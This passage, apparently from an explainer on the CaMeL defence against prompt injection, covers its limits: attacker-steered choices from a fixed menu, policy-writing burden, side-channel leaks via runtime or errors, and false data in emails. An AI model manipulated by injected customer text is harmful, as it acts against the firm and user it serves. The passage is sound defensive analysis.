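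Some tasks fail because the plan depends on the text. If the clerk types "do whatever this customer asks", the first model has nothing to base a plan on. The firm could offer a fixed menu, such as booking a visit, comparing gas use or passing the email to a person, and let the second model choose from it. An attacker could then make that model choose the wrong item but couldn't add a new one.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them from triggering too many approval requests. The paper acknowledges that some information can still leak through side effects, for example if a private value affects how long the program runs or whether it stops with an error. CaMeL can't detect false statements in the data. If the customer's email gives the wrong meter reading, the program will include it in the total.
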